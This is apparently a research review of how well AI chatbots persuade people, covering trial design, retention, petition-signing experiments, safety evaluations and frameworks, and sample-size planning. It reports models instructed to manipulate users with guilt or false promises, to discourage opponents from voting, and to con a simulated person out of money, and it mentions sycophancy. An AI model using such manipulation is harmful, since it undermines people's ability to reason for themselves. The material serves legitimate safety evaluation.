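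Comparing two persuasive treatments removes more of the bias. If a chatbot and a video argue for the same policy, both audiences know the desired answer, so most of the demand effect cancels when researchers subtract one result from the other. Likewise, participants eager to please would probably have raised the results for both versions of GPT-4o about equally, so the demand effect is a poor explanation for the 3.5-point difference between them.

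Asking for people's opinions both before and after a conversation makes the estimated effect more precise but may reveal the study's purpose. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this concern. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments with convenience samples of experienced survey-takers. Asking twice could also make the measured effect too small, if people stick to their first answer to appear consistent.

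Researchers can also disguise the follow-up survey so that participants don't recognise the study and adjust their answers to help it. Kalla and Broockman did this after their doorstep conversations by repeating the question among many others in a survey with no visible connection to the conversation. The disguise needs a delay to be convincing, so a smaller effect at follow-up could mean that the change in opinion faded or that participants had at first overstated it out of politeness.

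Behavioural outcomes discourage people from acting persuaded just to please, because doing so means giving something up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. About 61% chose a sponsored product when the chatbot could persuade freely, and 55.5% did when they were also given a warning and a "Sponsored" label, though the difference could be due to chance. The paper calls these shares persuasion rates, but they include people who would have chosen the product anyway. Participants could then keep their product or exchange it for cash. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion. If they had chosen only to please, more of them should have taken the cash.

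### How much remains after a month

Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect. In the British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. Retention was 36% for the first set of conversations, which covered ten issues, and 42% for the second, which covered a much broader range of issues.

For the American election trial, a referee's report in the *Peer Review File* (2025) puts retention at about 34% after 41 days, which leaves about half a point of the initial 1.4-point effect per chatbot. The supplement by Lin and colleagues also reports coefficients of 0.54 and 0.67 for voting intentions. These measure how closely each person's later change followed their immediate change, but they could be mistaken for higher retention rates. Both changes are measured from the same first answer, so any chance error in that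 answer makes them look more alike.

The result of the first Yale trial depended heavily on which outcome was used. Chen and colleagues repeated three immigration questions after five weeks and analysed the answers both as an average on the 1–5 scale and as the share in support on each question.

| Outcome | Immediate effect | Effect after five weeks | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three questions, 1–5 scale | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
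| Support for in-state tuition | 15.5 percentage points | 6.9 percentage points | 45% |
| Support for government help with college costs | 9.7 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points | 37% |
| Support for equal benefits to pay for college | 12.0 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points | 45% |

The paper's text gives 13 and 5 points for tuition, which would mean a retention of 38%. But these figures are probably rounded from the averages of the three questions, 12.4 and 5.3, which give 43%.

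A larger share of the initial effect can last when it is measured as movement on the scale than as the share of supporters, because people count as supporters only if they reach a cutoff. Someone who moves from 2 ("disagree") to 4 ("agree") and later settles at 3 has kept half of the movement but no longer counts as a supporter. If the chatbot moved many people just past the cutoff, a small shift back undoes much of the gain in support.

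Chance may also explain much of the difference, because retention is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If the two estimates are independent, then approximately

standard error of retention = √(SE₂² + r² × SE₁²)/E₁,

where E₁ is the immediate effect, r is retention, and SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the immediate and later effects. This gives an interval of 38% to 76% for the average of the three questions and 23% to 66% for tuition. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower, since the same people gave both sets of answers. They still overlap heavily, and the trials don't establish that one chatbot's effect lasts longer than another's.

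The effects of persuasion without a chatbot can also fade. In the same trial, the teacher's video kept 56% of its effect on the average of the three questions and 45% of its effect on support for tuition.

A demand effect that disappears by the follow-up makes genuine persuasion look less durable than it is. If a study measures an immediate effect of 13 points, 3 of which are politeness, and 5 points remain at the follow-up, then half of the real 10-point change lasted. Without correcting for politeness, the study would report that only 38% did.

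### People who don't come back

About a third of Yale participants missed the follow-up, at similar rates in every group (32% of the control group, 35% of the chatbot groups and 36% of the video group), so the later comparison between groups is reasonably fair. The retention figure has another problem, because it divides the effect among people who returned by the effect among everyone.

If the conversation initially had the same average effect on people who returned for the second survey and those who didn't, retention depends on how much of the effect the missing third kept. If they lost all of it, the average effect in the original sample after five weeks would be 0.66 × 0.206, or 0.136, and retention would be 37% instead of 57%. If they kept all of it, retention would be 72%. It would be better to calculate both the initial and five-week effects using only people who returned, though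 the result would still describe only people who answer a second survey.

In one analysis of the American election trial, Lin and colleagues pessimistically assumed that everyone who didn't return for the follow-up would have given the same answer as before the conversation. The remaining effect was still clearly above zero.

An initial measurement and a single follow-up a month later can't show the course of the decline. If 40% of the effect is left after a month, it might keep losing 60% of its size every month, which would leave 16% after two months, or it might have dropped quickly and then settled, in which case 40% might last until election day.

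### Getting people to sign

A change of opinion can last without leading to action. In their two petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions, six of which were the same in both. The first, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and used five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The second, in March 2026, compared eight persuasion strategies.

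To sign the petition, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it. Anyone who stopped partway counted as not having signed. The experiments also measured several other actions. The table gives effects relative to a control group that had a neutral conversation with a chatbot.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
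|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 percentage points | 19.7 percentage points |
| Directing charity money to the organisation instead of elsewhere | 11.3 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |
| Donating from their own bonus | 4.9% of the bonus, or £0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 more clicks | Not measured |

The result for clicking is no longer statistically significant when the petition about child poverty is excluded, but the other results held across the petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own effects on signing were as large as or larger than many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although the earlier results varied widely.

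Signing is better evidence than a survey answer, because a real organisation receives the person's name. Demand effects are still possible, since people were in a paid study and the chatbot had just urged them to sign. The control group could sign too, but nobody had tried to persuade them to. Part of the effect may therefore come from a direct personal request, which is also how canvassers collect signatures.

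### Opinion and action move separately

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the chatbots that changed opinion most also gained the most signatures. They compared each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing, where a condition was a group with the same model and type of conversation or the same strategy. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two effects rose together in a straight line, was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

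Instructions to give facts about the issue worked better than other instructions for changing opinions, but not for getting people to sign. In the first experiment, they raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13. In the second, the same strategy was among the best for changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A combined strategy that let the model choose among all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2.

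The chatbots also changed opinion mainly among people who didn't already support the petition strongly, while they increased signing mainly among those who did. This analysis was exploratory, but a check found that ceiling effects didn't explain the difference. The pattern makes sense because supporters have little room to change their opinion but may never have come across the petition, whereas sceptics can warm to a cause without wanting to sign.

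The American election trial found a similar pattern in people's stated likelihood of voting, though nobody checked who voted. On a 0–100 scale, the chatbot for Trump raised his supporters' likelihood by 2.6 points, and the chatbot for Harris raised her supporters' by 2.4. Neither detectably changed it among the other candidate's supporters, although the chatbots had instructions to discourage them from voting. Vargiu and Nai conclude that the chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at mobilising supporters, but the comparison is biased against mobilisation because most supporters had already put their likelihood at 100 and could not raise it.

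### How much the missing correlation proves

With so few conditions, the true correlation could be considerable even though the measured one is near zero. The standard method for correlations gives a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. If the true correlation was the same in both, combining them gives a narrower interval of −0.37 to 0.51. So a moderate relationship is still possible, but a very close one is unlikely.

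Noise also pulls correlations towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of opinion effects × reliability of signing effects).

Reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that isn't due to sampling error. In the second experiment, the test for differences in signing between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Reliability is therefore roughly (22.4 − 7)/22.4, or 69%. If the opinion effects were almost free of error, a true correlation of 0.5 between them and the signing effects would appear as 0.42, so noise is a smaller problem here than the small number of strategies.

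The first experiment was noisier because each condition had only about 430 people. Sampling error alone would make the measured effects on signing vary by around 2 percentage points. If the real effects varied no more than that, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35.

The similarity of the strategies also limits the test. Every persuasive chatbot in the second experiment had instructions to get a signature, and their effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 percentage points. Comparing them with chatbots that argued for the cause without mentioning the petition might have shown a closer link between opinion and action.

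The findings on information are more convincing than the correlations. Participants' reports of how much they had learned correlated strongly with effects on opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but only weakly with effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16), so a strong relationship could be detected even with so few conditions. The fact-based strategy came last for signing, but this is weaker evidence because most of the strategies it was compared with came from research on how to make people act.

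The correlations compare chatbots, not individuals, so they don't rule out that changing someone's mind affects what they do. A person who comes to support a petition may well become more likely to sign it, even if the chatbot that changes the most minds doesn't collect the most signatures.

Signing a petition also takes only a minute and commits the person to nothing more than receiving some emails. Voting requires a trip or a postal ballot, and voting for the other party can mean abandoning a long-held loyalty. Hackenburg and colleagues call the actions relatively low-cost.

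### What this means for baselines

A baseline drawn from opinion scales can show whether a chatbot's effect on opinion is unusual, but it can't predict an effect on behaviour. In the second petition experiment, the chatbots raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, but support rose by only about 4 points out of 100, less than half the average in the 2025 British policy trials. A reader who saw only the change in support would have judged the chatbots weak. Nor is a large effect on policy opinions a reason to expect an effect on voting, since campaign contact shortly before a general election changes hardly any votes.

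The baseline for an action should therefore come from experiments on the same action requiring similar effort, such as earlier petition drives for signatures and field experiments on turnout for voting. Much of what researchers know about persuasive chatbots comes from opinion scales, including the findings that conversation persuades more than written messages and that facts persuade more than stories. These rankings could change when the goal is to make people act.

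Measuring action instead of opinion also changes which audience is relevant. A sample with many opponents raises the average effect on opinion but would probably lower the effect on signing. People who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot may mostly be supporters already, so a trial could find almost no change in opinion and miss the chatbot's main effect if it didn't record what those supporters did next.

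## Ratings, simulated listeners and other tests used in AI evaluation

A randomised trial that measures opinions or signatures can require thousands of paid participants, and AI developers release new models every few months, so they have also used cheaper tests. Some collect people's ratings of a text, and others replace the human listener with a second AI model. These tests are useful only if they rank messages or models in roughly the same order as a trial of real opinion change would.

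### Rating how persuasive a text seems

In the simplest test, people read a message and rate how persuasive it is, often from 1 to 5. Researchers call the average rating perceived effectiveness. Health campaigns have long used such ratings to choose between draft advertisements.

The usual evidence for using ratings is that people who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it afterwards. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 estimates and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes.

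That correlation can't show whether ratings identify the more persuasive of two messages. Suppose supporters of a policy rate both messages 5 and end at 80 on a 0–100 opinion scale, while opponents rate both messages 2 and end at 30. Ratings and final opinions correlate perfectly across readers, even though which message they read made no difference. A campaign choosing between messages needs a correlation across messages, which shows whether messages with higher average ratings also change opinion more.

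O'Keefe's 2018 review compared ratings with actual effectiveness in 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was also more effective in 58% of pairs (simple 95% interval, about 50% to 66%), which O'Keefe could not distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Ratings may do better when one message is far more effective than the other, but a developer comparing two similar models would learn little from them.

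In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several messages about COVID-19 as more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate, randomly assigned groups. But across three studies, none of the four consistently raised people's intention to follow COVID-19 guidelines more than the standard message did.

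People are hardly better at predicting what will persuade others. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with measured effects. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, the researchers gathered 172 political messages, and both campaign professionals and members of the public barely beat chance at predicting which would work. Forecasting what will persuade others is a different task from rating one's own reaction, but the result suggests that experts can't reliably tell how persuasive a chatbot's arguments are by reading them.

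*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) points out that viewing a message more favourably doesn't necessarily change a person's attitude, so earlier research had not settled whether AI-written messages persuade.

Measuring attitudes directly is a much better shortcut. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares effects from 317 studies and concludes that one message's advantage over another is very similar whether the outcome is attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The petition experiments are an exception, since the strategies that changed opinion most did not gain the most signatures.

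### Win rates against human writers

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a test that uses ratings to compare replies written by AI models and by people. The test is based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who changes their mind awards the successful reply a "delta". OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models answer the same posts. Human evaluators then graded the replies from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 evaluations.

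OpenAI reports the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one, and calls this the model's percentile among humans. GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1 and two other models all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

The forum's deltas record real changes of mind, but the test replaces them with grades from evaluators who may never have held the opinion in question. It therefore measures perceived persuasiveness and shares the weaknesses of other such measures. A percentile also doesn't show how large an effect is. If every human reply moved readers by 3.0 points and every AI reply by 3.1, a perfect measurement would put the AI at the 100th percentile, although its advantage would hardly matter.

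In another test, people saw two short political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive. An early version of o1, without its final safety training, won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI left out the finished version because it refused to write political persuasion. Such a refusal is useful safety information, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got around the safeguard.

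### Anthropic's before-and-after test

*Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (Anthropic, April 2024) came closer to measuring opinion change. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it by a person or a Claude model, and rated the claim again. Anthropic measured persuasiveness as the average change in rating. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, were about as persuasive as those written by people.

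The main objection is that no control group answered the same questions twice without reading an argument for the claim. Anthropic included a check in which participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Opinions on settled facts hardly vary, so this check can detect careless answers but not regression to the mean on issues where people are unsure. It also can't account for any wish to please the researcher on questions with no correct answer.

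These problems affect the measured size of the opinion changes more than the comparison between authors, where most of the bias cancels out. The test is reasonable evidence that Claude 3 Opus matched those human writers, but weak evidence of how much either changed people's opinions.

### AI models as listeners

Replacing the audience with an AI model removes the cost of participants. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and another, GPT-4o, plays someone who has just received $100. The test measures the share of conversations that end in a payment and the share of the available money that the con artist obtains. Across 1,000 conversations, the finished version of o1 received a payment 27% of the time but only 4% of the money, or about $15 per payment. The version without final safety training received payments less often, about 24% of the time, but obtained 5% of the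 money, or about $21 per payment, so the two measures rank the versions differently on manipulation.

In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get a second model, which simulates a human, to say a secret codeword without the second model guessing that it is the codeword. The score is the share of games the first model wins. OpenAI found that the o1 models did about 20% better than GPT-4o, although people had found o1's political messages slightly less persuasive than GPT-4o's. Steering a conversation towards a word is evidently a different skill from writing political messages, and the game doesn't include a human whose opinion could change.

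Google DeepMind has used simulated listeners to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, which it defines as persuading them in ways that bypass or weaken their ability to reason. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which a chatbot played a user with a decision to make and talked to Gemini, and researchers counted the manipulative cues in Gemini's replies. Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a separate study with people found no significant difference in how well the two models changed beliefs and behaviour.

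*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro talked with them about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some versions were told to use manipulative techniques, while others were given only a hidden goal to argue for and told not to deceive. Another AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and social pressure.

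When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. Both rates were higher with simulated users, so simulation overstated how often Gemini uses these cues with people. Although the instruction made cues more common, it made little difference to how often beliefs changed on policy questions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and maligning other groups with more. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

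Counting manipulative cues is still useful, because an attempt to manipulate can be wrong even if it fails. Tests of a model's willingness to persuade are useful for the same reason. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Safety training can raise or lower this rate without changing the model's ability to persuade.

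### What developers track

Developers of the most advanced models publish frameworks that list the severe risks they test for and the capability levels that call for extra safeguards. These developers treat persuasion very differently. The table also includes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models but doesn't release any.

| Organisation | What it has measured | Place in its framework | Threshold tied to human persuaders |
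|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ratings, win rates and games between models (2024) | Tracked until April 2025 | Until then, partly: a comparison with top human writers |
| Anthropic | Agreement before and after reading an argument (2024) | Outside the commitments in its October 2024 policy | None in that policy |
| Google DeepMind | People's beliefs and actions after a conversation, compared with reading cards; manipulative cues | Tracked, with an exploratory threshold | None; the reference is the absence of generative AI |
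| UK AISI | Opinion change in randomised trials | No release framework | None |

OpenAI's 2024 approach was the closest to a human baseline. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk because its arguments were about as persuasive as human text but no better than those of top human writers. A score above the 95th percentile on the ChangeMyView test would have counted as clearly superhuman. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop assessing persuasion and manipulation before release and instead monitor for manipulation afterwards. In 2026, AI outperformed elite debaters in typed conversation, a result that would have been relevant to the old threshold.

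In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because it considered the risk too poorly understood. UK AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers helped to run the British trials on 707 issues, so it has some of the strongest evidence on persuasion of the four. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities that xAI assesses under its framework.

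Google's manipulation threshold is the most explicit one still in use. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. The definition includes no numerical cutoff, and Google describes the threshold as exploratory. Manipulation was still one of the framework's categories in October 2026, but it is not on Google's list of the thresholds that its new model might be approaching, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

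Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the threshold, based mainly on a study of 610 people in the United Kingdom. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could choose from a set of manipulative techniques, and the rest read cards with common arguments for or against a position. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 421 people talked to each model. With groups of that size, two shares near 50% have to differ by about 7 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable, so the study could have missed a modest improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

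The cards also make the results hard to compare with other trials. Google calls the people who read them a control group, but the cards argue for one side, so they are a comparator. The more persuasive the cards are, the smaller the chatbot's measured advantage. Akbulut and colleagues found the chatbot least effective on health, where the cards were unusually effective. They had presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which people may have trusted more. The weak result on health could be due to the chatbot, the cards or both.

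Google reports odds ratios, which can't be interpreted without a starting level. An odds ratio of 2 raises a share of 10% to 18%, but a share of 50% to 67%. Results for India also differed significantly from those for the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A threshold decision based on British participants may therefore not hold elsewhere.

A human baseline would make such thresholds easier to interpret, but it wouldn't be enough to determine how dangerous a model is, because that also depends on how many people the model talks to. A chatbot only as persuasive as an average canvasser can hold millions of conversations at once, so it could do more harm than one that outperforms every debater but has few users.

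### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

The tests so far concern models told to persuade or manipulate, or models discussing topics where persuasion would be harmful. Most people use ordinary assistants, which can also change their views. *DeliberationBench*, by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, tests whether these changes resemble those from organised public deliberation.

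Hewitt and colleagues use the deliberative poll as their standard, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then repeat the survey. Hewitt and colleagues took results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and the design of AI chatbots. Each poll had between 393 and 962 American participants.

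For the comparison, 4,088 Americans recruited through Prolific discussed the same subjects with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The study covered 65 policy proposals grouped into 12 topics, and each participant rated the proposals in one topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model as a discussion partner, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

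Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after conversations with the models. This correlation was statistically significant for the questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such correlation, so discussing the topic probably caused it. Noise in both sets of results makes the measured correlation weaker than the true one.

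The six models had similar effects on opinion, but participants rated them very differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 much lower marks on most qualities. This is further evidence that people's ratings of a conversation poorly predict how much it changes their opinions.

### Why 0.94 to 1.30 is not a treatment effect

The study's most quotable numbers are easy to misread. Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. On a 0–100 scale these would be 9.4 and 13 points, close to the effects in the British trials, where chatbots had instructions to persuade. But the British figures are average treatment effects, while these are averages of the size of each person's change, with nothing subtracted for the control group:

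average size of change = mean of |after − before|.

The vertical bars remove the sign, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If half the participants move up by one unit and half move down by one, the average size of the change is 1 and the average effect is 0.

Random variation in people's answers also produces changes of this size. If a person's answers are normally distributed around a settled view with a standard deviation of s, two answers differ by 1.13 × s on average. Without any persuasion, a standard deviation of 0.83 would produce the 0.94, and one of 1.15 would produce the 1.30.

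Answers changed more in the treated group than in the control group, so the conversations had some influence. Subtracting the control group's average size of change would remove much of the noise, but the result would still combine movement in both directions. Hewitt and colleagues describe the changes as modest compared with those in trials where models were told to persuade. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views, but this is a self-report and doesn't measure a shift in support.

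### Where chatbots and deliberation differ

In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was practically unchanged (0.03 points wider, p = 0.71).

The standard deviation of opinions, another measure of disagreement, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. The rise was significant compared with opinions before the conversations, but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the chatbots did not reduce disagreement, but it does not yet show that they increased it.

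Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could be the reason. A simpler possibility is that people in a deliberative poll meet citizens who disagree with them, while chatbot users talk only to a machine. The study can't separate these explanations.

### Is deliberation a good standard?

The main argument for using deliberation as a standard is that people can accept the procedure without agreeing on where opinion should end up. A test that counted every shift to the left or right as bias would penalise a chatbot for giving relevant facts. Participants in a deliberative poll hear balanced information and opposing views, and any who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they accept. A chatbot that moves people in the same direction might be informing them in a similar way.

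But opinions can move in a similar direction for different reasons. A chatbot could reach the same average result with false claims or flattery, and the correlation would not reveal it. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts, so a chatbot that moved every opinion three times as far as the polls did would score just as well. Averages can also conceal a lot, as the result on polarisation shows.

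The polls are an imperfect standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and the method reflects Western liberal ideas about how people should form opinions. Poll results also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues on which the facts had changed. A chatbot with newer or better information than the poll's participants had might rightly move opinion in the opposite direction from the poll.

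These weaknesses matter less if researchers use deliberation to find conversations worth inspecting rather than to certify a model as safe. When a chatbot and a poll move opinion in opposite directions, researchers can read the transcripts and check the claims. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially concerned by differences that benefit the model's developer. About half of the proposals in their own study concern how companies should design chatbots, so those are a natural place to look for such differences.

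## Planning and reading a trial

Suppose a research team wants to know how far a chatbot can move opinion of a candidate in a national election. One group will talk for several minutes with a chatbot that argues for the candidate, a control group will talk with the same model about recycling, and everyone will rate the candidate from 0 to 100 before and after. The number of people the team needs depends on how large an effect it expects.

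### Choosing the expected effect

In earlier trials, a single chatbot moved preferences by 1.4 points in the American presidential election and by about 5 in the Canadian and Polish ones. Candidate advertisements tested in surveys moved ratings by about 1 or 2 points. The team settles on an expected effect of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points for its uncertainty, so a true effect below −1 or above 7 would surprise it.

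The expected effect should come from outside the trial. Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn that a study's own data and isolated published results can both overestimate an effect. *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis (“power calculations”)* (Gelman, 2017) gives the example of a small experiment with an estimate of 42 and a standard error of 20. A researcher planning the next study should probably not assume an effect of 42, or even 22, which is one standard error lower. The same caution applies to an estimate from a small pilot of the chatbot.

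### From expected effect to sample size

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²(1 − ρ²)/δ².

Here δ is the expected effect, σ is the standard deviation of the final answers, and ρ is the correlation between first and final answers. An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would by chance give a non-significant result. A true effect 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, raises the chance of a significant result, called the power, to 80%. The standard error is σ√(2(1 − ρ²)/n), and setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

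With σ = 30, the team needs these numbers per group:

| Expected effect | No earlier answer | Earlier answer, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,110 | 5,080 |
| 1.4 points | 7,200 | 2,590 |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 565 |
| 5 points | 565 | 203 |
| 10 points | 141 | 51 |

Halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample, so an overly optimistic estimate makes the trial too small. If the team plans for an effect of 3 points and the true effect is 1.4, its power is only 26%. Its chance of a significant positive result, averaged over all the effects it considers plausible, is about 65%. A cautious team would plan for the smallest effect it would not want to miss.

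Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, derived the factor (1 − ρ²) for medical trials and checked it with simulations. The factor applies to a regression that includes the first answer. Comparing average changes from first to final answer requires more people, because the factor is then 2 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.8, the team would need 627 people per group instead of 565. At ρ = 0.5, comparing changes would require as many people as comparing final answers alone.

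The formula also assumes that the first answer predicts the final one equally well in both groups. If a chatbot moves opponents further than supporters, this assumption fails and the calculated sample size is only approximate. Borm and colleagues advise researchers to name any other traits in the regression in advance, since choosing them after seeing the data can produce spurious results.

### The cost of asking twice

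In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) found that asking for participants' opinions before treatment as well as after it reduced the measured effect by 20% on average (11.5% to 28.5%). They ran six experiments on each of three American samples, with 13,163 people in all, and randomly varied whether participants answered twice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) had largely dismissed this worry after a smaller test, in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*.

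It also roughly halved the standard error. In the experiments that compared separate groups, as the team's trial does, the standard error fell by 31% to 48%. These reductions correspond to correlations of roughly 0.72 to 0.85, so 0.8 is a realistic assumption.

If asking twice shrinks a 3-point effect to 2.4, the team needs about 880 people per group, still far fewer than the 1,570 needed when asking only once. When the effect shrinks by 20%, asking first reduces the number of participants needed only if the correlation between the two measurements exceeds 0.6. Putting more questions between the measurements did little to change the results, so the team can ask twice even in a short survey. A baseline from experiments that asked only once may be about a quarter higher than the effect the same message would have in the team's trial.

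*Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the gain in precision also assumes the extra questions don't drive people away. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, dropout and failed attention checks removed 3.6% of the people assigned to a group. At that rate, the team would need to recruit about 1,170 people to finish with 1,130. If the team paid about £12 an hour, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, a 15-minute survey of that size would cost about £3,500 before the recruitment company's fees.

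### Why party differences need so many people

The team also wants to know whether the chatbot works better on one party's supporters. Suppose the sample is evenly split between the parties, and the effect is 4.5 points among the rival party's supporters and 1.5 points among the candidate's own. The average effect and the difference between the two groups are then both 3 points.

Each party's effect is estimated from half the sample, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one effect from the other adds their variances, which doubles the total again. The difference therefore has four times the variance of the average effect and twice the standard error. To measure a 3-point difference as reliably as a 3-point average effect, the team needs four times as many people, or about 4,520 instead of 1,130.

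If the effects are 3.75 and 2.25 points, the difference is only 1.5 points. The standard error has to halve again, which requires another fourfold increase in the sample, to about 18,080 participants. This calculation follows the rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), in which Gelman argues that a difference half as large as the average effect is a sensible default. At £3 each, the participants would cost about £54,000.

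A trial with the original 1,130 people has only 10% power to detect that 1.5-point difference. Statistically significant estimates in the right direction would average about 5 points, more than three times the true difference. A large party difference in a trial of ordinary size is therefore more likely to be exaggerated than a large average effect is.

These multiples assume an even split and depend on the size of the difference. If 80% of the sample supported one party, the team would need 56% more people on top of that. Prior opinion can be easier to study than party. If half the participants in the British policy trials were initial opponents, the difference between them and everyone else was larger than the average effect, so about 2.6 times the sample would be enough.

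Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes the common error of concluding that an effect differs between subgroups because it is significant in only one. Suppose a chatbot moves one party by 4 points and the other by 2, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 6, so the effect may be the same in both parties.

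### The control group and the comparator

A control conversation in the same interface costs as much as a persuasive one of the same length, because the team pays for the same amount of time. A short video would be cheaper, but the estimate would then include any effect of chatting itself. When a trial tests several chatbots, they can share a control group, which should be larger than each of the other groups. Hackenburg and colleagues planned for 2,000 people in the control group and 1,000 for each of eight persuasion strategies. Splitting those 10,000 people equally among the nine groups would have made the standard error of each strategy's estimated effect about 10% larger.

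If the team adds an advertisement as a comparator, it has to decide what to hold equal:

- Matching on time would set a seven-minute conversation against seven minutes of video or text. It tests whether conversation makes better use of the audience's attention, but few campaigns would ask anyone to watch seven minutes of advertising.
- Matching on normal use would set the conversation against an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. It answers a campaign's practical question, but a chatbot could win simply because it had more time.

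With enough money, the team could include both. The chatbot's advantage over an advertisement is usually smaller than its effect, so it is harder to detect. If the chatbot moves opinion by 3 points and the advertisement by 2, the team needs about 5,080 people in each of those groups to detect the 1-point difference. It should also use several advertisements, because their quality varies.

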